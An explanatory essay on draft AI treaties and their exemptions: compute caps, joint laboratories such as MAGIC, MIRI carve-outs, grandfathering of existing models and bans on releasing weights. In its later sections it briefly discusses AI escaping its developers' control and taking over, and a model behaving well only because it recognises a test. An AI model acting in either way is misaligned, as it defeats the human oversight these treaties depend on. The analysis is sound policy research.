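# Exemptions for joint AI laboratories and for existing models in draft AI treaties

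## What do draft AI treaties limit, and where do exceptions enter?

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have published several draft treaties that would ban using more than a set amount of computation to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Many of the drafters fear that companies will otherwise build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it. No such treaty is in force, and states have not negotiated any of the drafts.

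Some drafts exempt one laboratory, run jointly by several states, from their main rule, so it may train models that no one else may train. All of the drafts must also address powerful models that companies finished training before the treaty began, including whether the owners may keep running them, improve them, or put them online for anyone to download. Such exceptions might win over governments that would refuse a flat ban, but they might also leave the most capable AI in very few hands or allow so much that the ban no longer works.

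### What the drafts count

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and modify the model.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into this process. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

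training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Take an invented model, M, with 100 billion weights and 8.3 trillion tokens of training text. The rule gives about 5×10^24 FLOP. Real models of that size exist: Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the same figure for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Their agreement is known as the MIRI draft, after their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It has a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a cap being the amount of training compute above which a treaty forbids ordinary developers to train a model. M is five times over.

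Compute appeals to drafters because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data. Inspectors can also check the chips that perform the operations, and few companies make suitable ones. NVIDIA's H100, a chip for AI work, performs at most about 10^15 of the relevant operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a long training run. At that rate, 5,000 chips would train M in about a month. The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach the cap and about 25 years to train M.

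Compute is also an attractive thing to limit because it tends to track capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls quite regularly as training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws, and models that predict better are usually more useful for all kinds of tasks.

Pre-training is the first large training run, in which the model learns from a huge amount of general text. Post-training is all the training that follows, in which developers use worked examples, human ratings or problems with checkable answers to teach the model to follow instructions, reason at length or carry out tasks by itself. Inference means running the model without changing its weights. It also takes compute, and using more of it on a hard question often improves the answer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of the proposals, reports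 disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training compute or also include post-training and inference. The MIRI draft sets a separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute used to train M.

Two more terms matter for the exceptions. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer could collect millions of M's answers and train a smaller model on them with 5×10^23 FLOP, half the cap. The smaller model would probably be less capable than M, but it could well be better than a model trained with the same compute without distillation. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, and it rises as methods improve. Once it has risen fivefold, any developer can train a model as capable as M with 10^24 FLOP and stay within the rule.

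### Why the cap is only a proxy

Compute is an indirect measure of the danger that concerns the drafters, because more compute does not guarantee a particular skill, and a skill is not necessarily a threat. Scaling laws are observed regularities that may not hold, and they describe average prediction error better than they forecast particular skills. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's example of a model that answers questions about biology but may not be able to help a novice build a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce especially dangerous capabilities. They chose a low cap because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

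Scholefield and colleagues describe problems with several alternatives to compute as a measure. The number of weights rises with compute and is harder to monitor. Training data quality has no standard measure, and a model's design is hard to reduce to a number. Testing directly for dangerous abilities is also difficult, because capability is hard to predict before training and the tests are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs such tests, has said that they cannot certify a system as safe.

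Compute is still useful as what the review calls an "initial filter", and existing law uses it that way. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money. A cap's errors are much more serious, because it would stop a useful medical model at 2×10^24 FLOP and allow a dangerous one at 9×10^23.

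Drafters have tried to soften this by making the threshold adjustable. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose that the treaty's parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body can revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by the United States or China, and its head can change key ones in an emergency for up to thirty days. The same draft restricts research into more efficient training, because otherwise developers could train more capable models under the same cap every year. Exceptions also address the proxy's crudeness by letting a treaty body, or a laboratory it trusts, do work that the threshold alone would rule out.

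### Who wrote the drafts

Most of the discussion concerns three texts. Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty for a global compute cap in 2023, and Miotti later developed it further (the Miotti draft). Tolga Bilge proposed the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (the TAISC draft) the same year. The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles and a commentary that borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical arms control.

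Looser proposals include one from the campaign group PauseAI and a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, both from 2024. Scholefield and colleagues make a milder proposal, in which a developer above their compute threshold would face audits and a network of national safety institutes could order a pause. The compute thresholds in this literature run from 10^21 FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10^25 (PauseAI). This ten-thousandfold spread among people who largely share the same worry suggests that compute is only loosely tied to danger.

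All of these authors are private individuals. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft outlines a gradual route instead. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits.

### Four kinds of clause

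If a treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP is in force, how it treats M, at 5×10^24 FLOP, depends on who trains M, for what purpose, and when.

A standing exemption lifts the cap for a particular institution. In the drafts, that institution is a joint laboratory run by several states under the treaty. A company that trained M would breach the treaty, but the joint laboratory could train M and then a successor without a new exception for either. Some drafts add a hard ceiling, a second and higher limit that binds everyone, including the laboratory. The TAISC draft sets this ceiling at 2.5×10^25 FLOP, so the laboratory could use up to five times as much compute as M.

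A case-by-case carve-out permits one specific activity. If a group of hospitals wanted to train a model as large as M on scans and patient records only, the treaty body could approve that run, attach conditions, and turn down the next applicant. The MIRI draft has a clause of this type, which lets its technical body authorise specialised runs, for instance for narrow safety or medical purposes. MIRI explains that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP also need approval under the draft, from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Those runs are below the cap, so that approval is ordinary licensing rather than an exception.

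Grandfathering lets something that existed before a rule took effect continue even though the rule would now forbid it. A treaty binds only the states that join it, its parties, and only from its entry into force, which often comes long after signature. The drafters therefore have to choose a cut-off date that separates existing models from new ones, and it need not be the date of entry into force. If the cut-off falls in June, a model whose training finished in March counts as existing and its owner has not broken the treaty, but a rival who trains an identical model in July has.

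Scher and colleagues want people to keep the use of current AI. This covers inference, so the owner of an existing model M may continue to run it and sell access to it. Further post-training and distillation are harder to exempt, because either could spread or extend M's abilities long after the cut-off date.

The remaining clause, a release ban, forbids publishing the weights of models above a threshold. Unlike the other three, it restricts rather than permits, but it determines how much a grandfathered model such as M can affect the world outside its owner's data centre. Without a ban, M's owner could post the weights the day after the treaty begins, and anyone with enough hardware could then run M and retrain it without inspection. A ban would keep M with its owner unless someone stole it. If the owner had already published the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120B before the MIRI draft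 appeared, a ban could stop new postings but could not recover existing copies.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are discussing limits on AI, but in much vaguer terms than the draft treaties. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on the need for joint limits, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". They also discussed superintelligence, but Trump did not elaborate on what the word meant. Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China.

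A second understanding from Shenzhen was that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. Neither government has published a limit on AI training, so there is no official cap to seek an exemption from.

Trump has also shown little enthusiasm for the rules and institutions that a treaty would need. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected worldwide rules for AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi asked for joint work on safety. Earlier, a White House official had said that Washington would press the G20 countries not to create new oversight bodies for AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). A joint laboratory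 and a body that grants exemptions would both be new international institutions, so this position, if it holds, is a more basic obstacle to the drafts than any disagreement over where to set the cap.

Britain is taking a different approach. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails, including independent checks on developers and the ability of people to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene, but no compute limit. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the think tank Chatham House in early December, Krasodomski (2026) warns that the effort needs the support of both the United States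 and China.

The most specific recent proposal is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also of 30 November, in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out the two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory that wanted to pass a threshold would first have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. The treaty drafters want every country to join for the same reason.

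They would measure something different, however. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and a lower score is better. This is closer to capability than compute is, and it would register gains in algorithmic efficiency that a compute cap misses. But one can only measure it on a model that already exists, at least in part. A developer can forecast the score from scaling laws, while an inspector who wants to stop a run before it starts would still be counting chips.

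The proposal also lacks most of what a treaty needs. Constantin notes that it sets no first limit, names nobody to check compliance and specifies no consequence for a laboratory that ignores the rules. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day. Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and from now on it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These promises do not bind Anthropic's competitors or any state.

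## Which drafts let a joint laboratory exceed the cap?

At least four published proposals let a joint laboratory exceed the cap. Bilge's TAISC draft and the framework convention by Cass-Beggs and colleagues both reserve the largest permitted training runs for a joint laboratory. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), describes a laboratory that would be the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs about as well as people at a wide range of mental work. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Wasil, also recommends MAGIC, as part of a longer list of policies.

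*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a full treaty text published a month after those two papers, does not include a joint laboratory. Neither does the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Both texts still contain ways to exceed the cap. In the MIRI draft, the main one is a clause on case-by-case exceptions. An earlier version of that clause has a different voting rule. It appears as *Article IV* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, needs no exemption because it has no flat ban.

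| Text | Cap for ordinary developers | Who may exceed it | Hard ceiling | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC draft, as described by Scholefield and colleagues | 10^23 FLOP | Joint AI Safety Laboratory | 2.5×10^25 FLOP | The treaty exempts the laboratory in advance |
| MAGIC, in Hausenloy and colleagues and *Taking control* | 10^24 FLOP | MAGIC | No figure; MAGIC stops if it cannot prove its models safe | The treaty exempts MAGIC in advance |
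| Framework convention, as described by Scholefield and colleagues | "Tolerable" risk | International joint AI laboratory | "Unacceptable" risk | Depends on test results |
| Miotti draft | 10^24 FLOP | Nobody | The cap itself | A future agency could lift the ban |
| MIRI draft, earlier version | 10^24 FLOP | Holders of a carve-out | No figure | The agency, with the Director-General's judgement and two thirds of the Executive Council |
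| MIRI draft, November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Holders of a carve-out | No figure; nobody may build superintelligence | The technical body, on the Director-General's judgement, unless the US or China vetoes |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None | Any developer, subject to audits | None | A network of safety institutes can order a pause |

### How far apart the caps are

The caps in the drafts are closer together than the published comparisons suggest. Among the texts in the table that ban training above a stated number of operations, the caps differ by a factor of ten. The Miotti draft bans training above its Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list its threshold as 10^21 FLOP, which would make it the strictest text by far, but that is the draft's Danger Threshold, where regulation begins. A developer above the Danger Threshold would have to show that it follows suitable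 safeguards, such as outside audits, information security and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The wide range of thresholds in this literature, from 10^21 to PauseAI's 10^25, therefore includes both points where regulation begins and points where training is banned.

Most of these texts have a similar lower tier, which starts at 10^22 FLOP in the MIRI draft. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a "Frontier Threshold", above which national authorities would require reports and regular audits, and a higher "Horizon Threshold", above which training would be illegal by default. *Taking control* would require companies somewhat below the cap to provide positive evidence that their work is safe. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would reach Miotti's Danger Threshold in about two days, so a small university group could be regulated.

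Two drafts with the same figure can still set different limits if they count operations differently. A computer can store the numbers in a calculation with more or fewer bits, and AI developers often save time by using 16 or even 8 bits instead of 32. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no rule for converting shorter ones, so a developer who had used 1.6×10^24 16-bit operations could argue that they amount to 8×10^23 FLOP and are legal. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

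### Laboratories under a hard ceiling

The TAISC draft, as Scholefield and colleagues describe it, caps everyone except the Joint AI Safety Laboratory at 10^23 FLOP. Training the invented model M would take 5,000 H100s a month, but those chips would reach the cap in about 14 hours. The laboratory could run the same chips for nearly five months before reaching its hard ceiling of 250 times the cap. It would develop advanced AI and research both safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend.

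The TAISC draft's cap is so low that its exemption would give the joint laboratory a monopoly on a range of fairly ordinary models as well as on the most powerful ones. Under the Miotti and MIRI drafts, a company could still train a new model with 5×10^23 FLOP if it accepted oversight, but under the TAISC draft only the joint laboratory could. A company with a useful idea for such a model would presumably have to persuade the laboratory to take it up.

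The framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues sets limits by risk and uses no compute figure for its joint laboratory. (A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general aims and leaves most of the detail to later agreements.) If a model's risk is more than "tolerable", its development falls to an international joint AI laboratory. If the risk is "unacceptable", the laboratory may not develop it either until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

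Dividing models by risk would directly address what people are worried about. A small model that is good at designing pathogens would go to the laboratory, and a large but harmless one could stay with its company. But someone has to know a model's risk before deciding who may train it, and current tests cannot reliably measure that risk. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test question can shift a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might cause harm. A company could be well into a training run before anyone realised that the run belonged in the laboratory.

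Bilge's ceiling is much cruder, but inspectors could compare the planned training compute with it before the laboratory turned on any chips. No other proposal for a joint laboratory includes such a simple test.

### What MAGIC could do

MAGIC is the most fully developed proposal for a joint laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a footnote and want member states to lower it as training methods improve. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues consider this fairly easy because these companies already track how much computing their customers use. In the longer term, members would also control the supply of AI chips and refuse them to countries that had not joined. The paper plans the institution but does not work out the legislation, so it is not a treaty text.

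The consortium would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, the strongest available when the paper appeared. Its researchers would redesign these models so that their workings were easier to understand and the limits of their abilities were known in advance. They would first aim for a provably safe model no more capable than existing ones. MAGIC could build something stronger only after achieving this, and it would have to do so slowly. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

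That stop rule takes the place of a hard ceiling, and it is very strict as written. If nobody ever finds a proof, MAGIC never advances beyond the abilities of 2023. But the paper sets no standard of proof and does not identify who would judge one. It mentions a monitoring agency, but that agency would check that researchers use the best safety techniques, not decide whether a model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that the safer designs they hope to find have little empirical support so far. If the laboratory's own directors could decide what counts as proof, they would probably loosen the rule under pressure for results.

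Secrecy is the other main safeguard. MAGIC's computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they disclosed secrets. They could not join a similar project after leaving. The paper suggests somewhere like Singapore as a neutral site and cites the Manhattan Project, which kept its purpose hidden while employing about 130,000 people.

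The secrecy has to cover ideas as well as weights. MAGIC's researchers might well try to get the abilities of a large model out of a much smaller one, because smaller models are easier to inspect. If they succeeded and outsiders obtained the method, the outsiders could apply it to their own largest models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the consortium to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

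Any country could join MAGIC, but only a selected group of researchers would see its most advanced work. This restriction is hard to reconcile with MAGIC's promise to share the benefits with its members, so the paper proposes sharing products more freely than research. It predicts that MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Once MAGIC had checked that a result, such as a new drug design, was safe to release, it could share it with every member at almost no extra cost. If general-purpose systems followed, member states could deploy them and would have to divide the profits fairly.

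The paper also says that narrow AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, would carry on as before. That is true of most such systems, because they use little compute. But the cap applies to compute regardless of purpose, and unlike the MIRI draft, the proposal has no clause for narrow systems that need more. The hospitals that wanted to train a model as large as M on scans and patient records would have to ask MAGIC to do it.

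Two variants in the paper would change who benefits from the exemption. One is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, which might find safe designs sooner but would be harder to secure. The other is a "compute bank" that lets researchers elsewhere use MAGIC's chips remotely, under its monitoring. The paper leaves open whether these researchers could train models above the cap. If they could, the exemption would extend beyond MAGIC's own staff.

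*Taking control* keeps the cap at 10^24 FLOP, which it describes as around the size of ChatGPT, but gives MAGIC more to do. The consortium would enforce the cap, prepare for emergencies and research how to control very powerful AI. Scholefield and colleagues interpret the proposal as also letting MAGIC develop models above the cap, which would exempt it from the limit it enforces. In the plan that Miotti wrote with Hausenloy and Dennis, governments would do most of the enforcement.

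### The Miotti draft leaves the exemption for later

Miotti's draft makes no exception for an international body. Article II requires each party to prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, so any member state that hosted a joint laboratory would have to stop it from training above that cap. The ban on possession and use would also cover many existing models. The article also forbids human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of compute.

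Article VI, however, commits the parties to negotiate in good faith over an international agency that would enforce the treaty, adjust the thresholds and research "highly powerful" AI systems to learn how to control them. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

The agency would probably struggle to produce that evidence if it could not train, or even possess, a model above 10^24 FLOP. It might study smaller systems and hope that the findings applied to larger ones, but more likely the later agreement that created the agency would have to include the exemption that this treaty lacks. Miotti's introduction calls the MAGIC proposal "concrete and promising", so the omission does not look like a change of mind. Still, the treaty would oblige the parties only to negotiate, not to agree. Until they agreed,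 they could adjust the cap at their yearly conference, but no laboratory could lawfully exceed it.

### Case by case in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets up two bodies, and neither trains AI models. The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, decides policy. The Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, inspects how their owners use them and enforces the limits on research. The council appoints the body's Director-General for four years.

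Article IV(4) allows the technical body to authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General deems safe. A carve-out may permit training above 10^24 FLOP under the technical body's oversight. It may also make approval the default for certain runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so that makers of driving software, for instance, would not have to justify each run from scratch.

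Suppose the hospitals apply under this clause to train their model with 5×10^24 FLOP. The Director-General must judge the project safe, and either the United States or China can veto it in the council. The rules for every run above 10^22 FLOP then seem to apply too. Before training starts, the hospitals report their code, their data and the total compute they expect to use. They may use only methods on the technical body's whitelist. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must each approve the run in writing, which gives both countries a second chance to refuse. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can halt the run if it sees worrying abilities.

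Permission also changes how the other parties may treat the project. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues envisage that states could respond by imposing sanctions or, eventually, by disrupting the attempt. A carve-out removes that presumption, which might matter as much as the extra compute to a hospital consortium in a country that the great powers distrust.

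These procedures are demanding, but the clause sets no maximum size, no test of what "safe" means and no date on which a carve-out expires. The only ceiling is the general rule in Article I that no party may develop superintelligence by any means. The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would have to predict whether a run might produce such an AI, which nobody can yet do with confidence. This may not matter much for a model that reads scans. A carve-out for "safety evaluations" is more troubling, because a researcher could argue that testing for dangerous abilities requires building a model that has them.

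Article IV also contains a less obvious way to exceed the cap. A government that discovers an unauthorised run above the thresholds must report and stop it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves. The draft sets no criteria for this approval, so a lenient technical body could legalise runs that it would have refused if the developer had asked beforehand.

If the United States and China both wanted a joint laboratory, they could probably create one through these carve-outs. The Director-General could declare a shared project safe and renew its carve-out for each new model, and nothing in the wording of Article IV(4) restricts carve-outs to companies or to narrow systems. Scher and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they describe carve-outs as a way to protect safe, application-specific AI. They mention a "globally-monitored AI development project" only as one of several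 possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, along with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement that the methods work. Their joint project would therefore come at the end of the ban, whereas Bilge's laboratory would operate during it.

### How the MIRI clause changed

The version on the book's website has the same thresholds, but a carve-out needs the votes of two thirds of the Executive Council as well as the Director-General's judgement that the activity is safe. The November 2025 text replaced that vote with a veto. An applicant no longer needs the support of a large majority, but a single objection from the United States or China now blocks the carve-out. Under the two-thirds rule, the rest of the council could have outvoted a lone opponent.

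Other changes went the same way. The earlier draft, *Article III* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, let a simple majority of the council settle a proposed change if its members failed to reach consensus within 24 hours. The later draft requires consensus for every decision that the council initiates. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the earlier draft treated thirty days of silence from the treaty's agency as approval, although the agency could extend the deadline. The later draft requires the two inspectors' written consent. It evidently replaces something like an ordinary international organisation with a bargain between two powers that do not trust each other.

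The clause has not changed since then. In 2026, Scher and colleagues presented a shorter conference paper that has the same thresholds and still supports exemptions. It refers readers to the full paper for the treaty's articles.

### A treaty without an exempt laboratory

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on audits and pauses, and gives no institution special privileges. The audits would cover a developer's information security and management as well as its models. The PauseAI proposal also relies on tests. Its threshold combines 10^25 FLOP, the number of weights, and whether developers expect a model to surpass GPT-4.

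The Conditional AI Safety Treaty differs from MAGIC mainly in what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe. If M did well on a virology exam, auditors could reasonably disagree about what the result meant, as with Righetti's example of the biology model. MAGIC would have to stop, because it would not have proved M safe. Under the treaty, M's developer could probably continue until the national safety institutes concluded that the risk was unacceptable. Miotti and Wasil object to this sort of arrangement because they think developers should have to show that their models are safe, as companies in other dangerous industries do.

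## If training above the cap is too dangerous, why may a joint laboratory do it?

In an online discussion of the Miotti draft, one reader argued that exempting MAGIC from the cap would be a serious mistake. The reader reasoned that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely. An AI might escape its developers' control and take over, and the danger would be the same whether they worked for a company, an army or an international organisation. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, states will also want to exceed it for projects they consider vital, and the laboratory does not deserve its monopoly. If the cap is high enough that nobody can be certain exceeding it is safe, the laboratory cannot be certain either and should not train the model. The same argument applies to the TAISC draft's laboratory.

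The reader also argued that a government can politically defend a ban with no exceptions, even for national security or a cure for cancer, because the danger threatens everyone. It is much harder to tell a country that a technology is too dangerous for it but that a more responsible group will go ahead with it.

This argument assumes that training above the cap is about as risky at 2×10^24 FLOP as at 10^26, and about as risky in one careful laboratory as in twenty hurried ones. Supporters of a joint laboratory can dispute both assumptions. They can also accept that the laboratory would be dangerous but argue that its research, or its appeal to reluctant governments, justifies the danger.

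### One careful developer instead of many

Perhaps the cap has to be low only because so many rivals would race above it. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that safer designs usually perform less well. An AI system is more useful, and sells better, if it has an internet connection and plenty of computing power, so competition favours the less safe product. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes companies that say they would like to slow down and spend far more on safety, but expect their rivals to overtake them if they do. A single project would have no rivals to overtake it, so it could take as long as it liked.

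Simple arithmetic supports this, provided that the risks of different training runs are independent. If each run has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, the probability that at least one of n runs does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster (an invented figure), a joint laboratory that carried out five runs would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of causing one. Twenty equally careful companies that carried out five runs each would have a combined chance of 9.5 per cent. If haste raised the companies' risk per run to 1 per cent, their combined risk would be about 63 per cent.

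But the risks may not be independent. A badly configured computer affects one laboratory, whereas a training method that fails on very capable models will fail wherever anyone uses it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the best known methods fail in this way, the first laboratory to train a capable enough model faces that full risk, however few rivals it has. The reader seems to have had this kind of danger in mind. Scher and colleagues similarly write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body", and they reject a joint project meant to avoid racing, as they do the other alternatives to a halt.

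A second difficulty is that a cap without exceptions would also stop the race that might make twenty laboratories more dangerous than one, and it would leave no laboratory above the cap. The joint laboratory therefore has to achieve something that justifies its own risk. It might also face competitive pressure, since countries outside the treaty could start to catch up and its members would want results for their money.

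Recent events suggest that competition makes it harder for companies to slow down, but not impossible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some models or releasing them first to selected partners, and that OpenAI had also paused some training. But neither company was stopping altogether, and the pauses so far have lasted weeks, while Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades.

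### A ceiling above the cap

A hard ceiling would confine the joint laboratory to a middle band of training compute, which in the TAISC draft runs from 10^23 to 2.5×10^25 FLOP. If danger rises with compute, models in this band might be safe enough for one well-guarded laboratory but not for dozens of ordinary companies. States could still ask why they may not do the same work. A reasonable answer is that the work is safe only with precautions other countries can check, which is far easier at one site.

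Choosing the ceiling is difficult. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can tell whether 10^24 FLOP is too much, so it is hard to see how anyone could be confident about the TAISC ceiling of 2.5×10^25. That ceiling is two and a half times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The EU threshold only triggers extra duties, so the comparison does not prove that the band is dangerous, but its upper part is not obviously harmless.

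A fixed ceiling also allows more capable models every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. If that continued for two years, a run at the TAISC ceiling would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.25×10^26 FLOP when the treaty began. Progress can come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself.

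A treaty body could keep lowering the ceiling to compensate. But the joint laboratory would be doing some of the world's most advanced research on training methods, and if it resembled MAGIC, it would do that research in secret. Its staff might then be the only people who knew the ceiling needed to be lowered, so inspectors would need access to the laboratory's research as well as its chips.

### Learning from strong models

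Safety research is the main thing that could justify the risk. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that today's models often have abilities their makers did not expect, and that some are discovered only after millions of people have used the model.

MAGIC's first stage, making safer versions of existing models, does not require models more powerful than those that already exist. It might well require training above the cap, because the MIRI draft's cap is lower than the compute used to train several published models. But this supports an exemption with a ceiling near the level of existing models, rather than one that lets the laboratory keep training more powerful models.

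Scher and colleagues give a better reason for training above the cap. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems. If they are right, experiments on weak models cannot show whether a method will work on strong ones, and somebody will eventually have to train a strong model to find out. That experiment would be extremely dangerous, because they also expect that humanity could not recover from a failure at that level.

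How safely a joint laboratory could train above the cap depends largely on whether problems give some warning. If a fault that is catastrophic at 10^27 FLOP shows up in a mild form at 10^25, a laboratory can increase compute in small steps and stop when it sees the fault. OpenAI is trying something like this by itself. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones. (Reinforcement learning is a kind of post-training in which a model tries tasks and earns a reward for doing them well.) A joint laboratory could take smaller steps than a company with competitors. Nobody knows whether the warnings would always come in time, and a model that behaved well only because it recognised a test would give no warning.

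Some researchers hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research themselves, which would give a joint laboratory another reason to train strong models. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if the people in charge were much more cautious than the AI field is today. A joint laboratory is supposed to supply that caution. But their objections are mostly about the AI systems. The first human-level systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and better ones would be more dangerous to create. The researchers would also have to make these systems share their aims, or get honest work from systems that did not. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either and call the plan an irresponsible gamble.

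The joint laboratory would create a new problem if it succeeded. Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would then have to control inference as well as training, which would take much more invasive measures. A model that could automate AI research might also discover ways to train powerful systems on fewer chips. If the joint laboratory built such a model and somebody stole the weights, they could use it to get around the cap.

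### Would states accept a cap more readily?

A supporter could grant all of this and still favour the exemption for political reasons. If a major AI power refuses to sign a flat ban but would join a treaty that allowed a shared laboratory, the exemption might reduce the total risk even though the laboratory itself is risky. Hausenloy and colleagues treat membership as a major attraction because it would let countries outside the AI race influence how AI develops and share the benefits. They have developing countries particularly in mind, since these have little power over global technology companies and may suffer some of the worst damage from those companies' products.

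The online reader expected the opposite reaction, and Finke gives some reasons to take that expectation seriously. A global AI project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and if it succeeded it might become powerful relative to any one member. Few governments would normally create such a body. MAGIC's secrecy also means that a country could join, give up its own large training runs and still not know what the laboratory was building.

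A treaty can attract members in other ways that don't require anyone to train above the cap. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions where incentives are not enough. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility out of their paper, and no government has said that it would accept a cap only if the treaty also created a joint laboratory. As long as the US government opposes new international bodies for AI, including a laboratory probably makes a treaty harder to agree on.

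### A joint project as a way out of the ban

Scher and colleagues would accept a globally monitored project only at the end of the ban, once experts have a long record of solving alignment problems. Lifting the ban might also require strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and world leaders could add requirements about unemployment or the concentration of power. The project would then largely avoid the dilemma, because people would have good reason to think they could control what it built.

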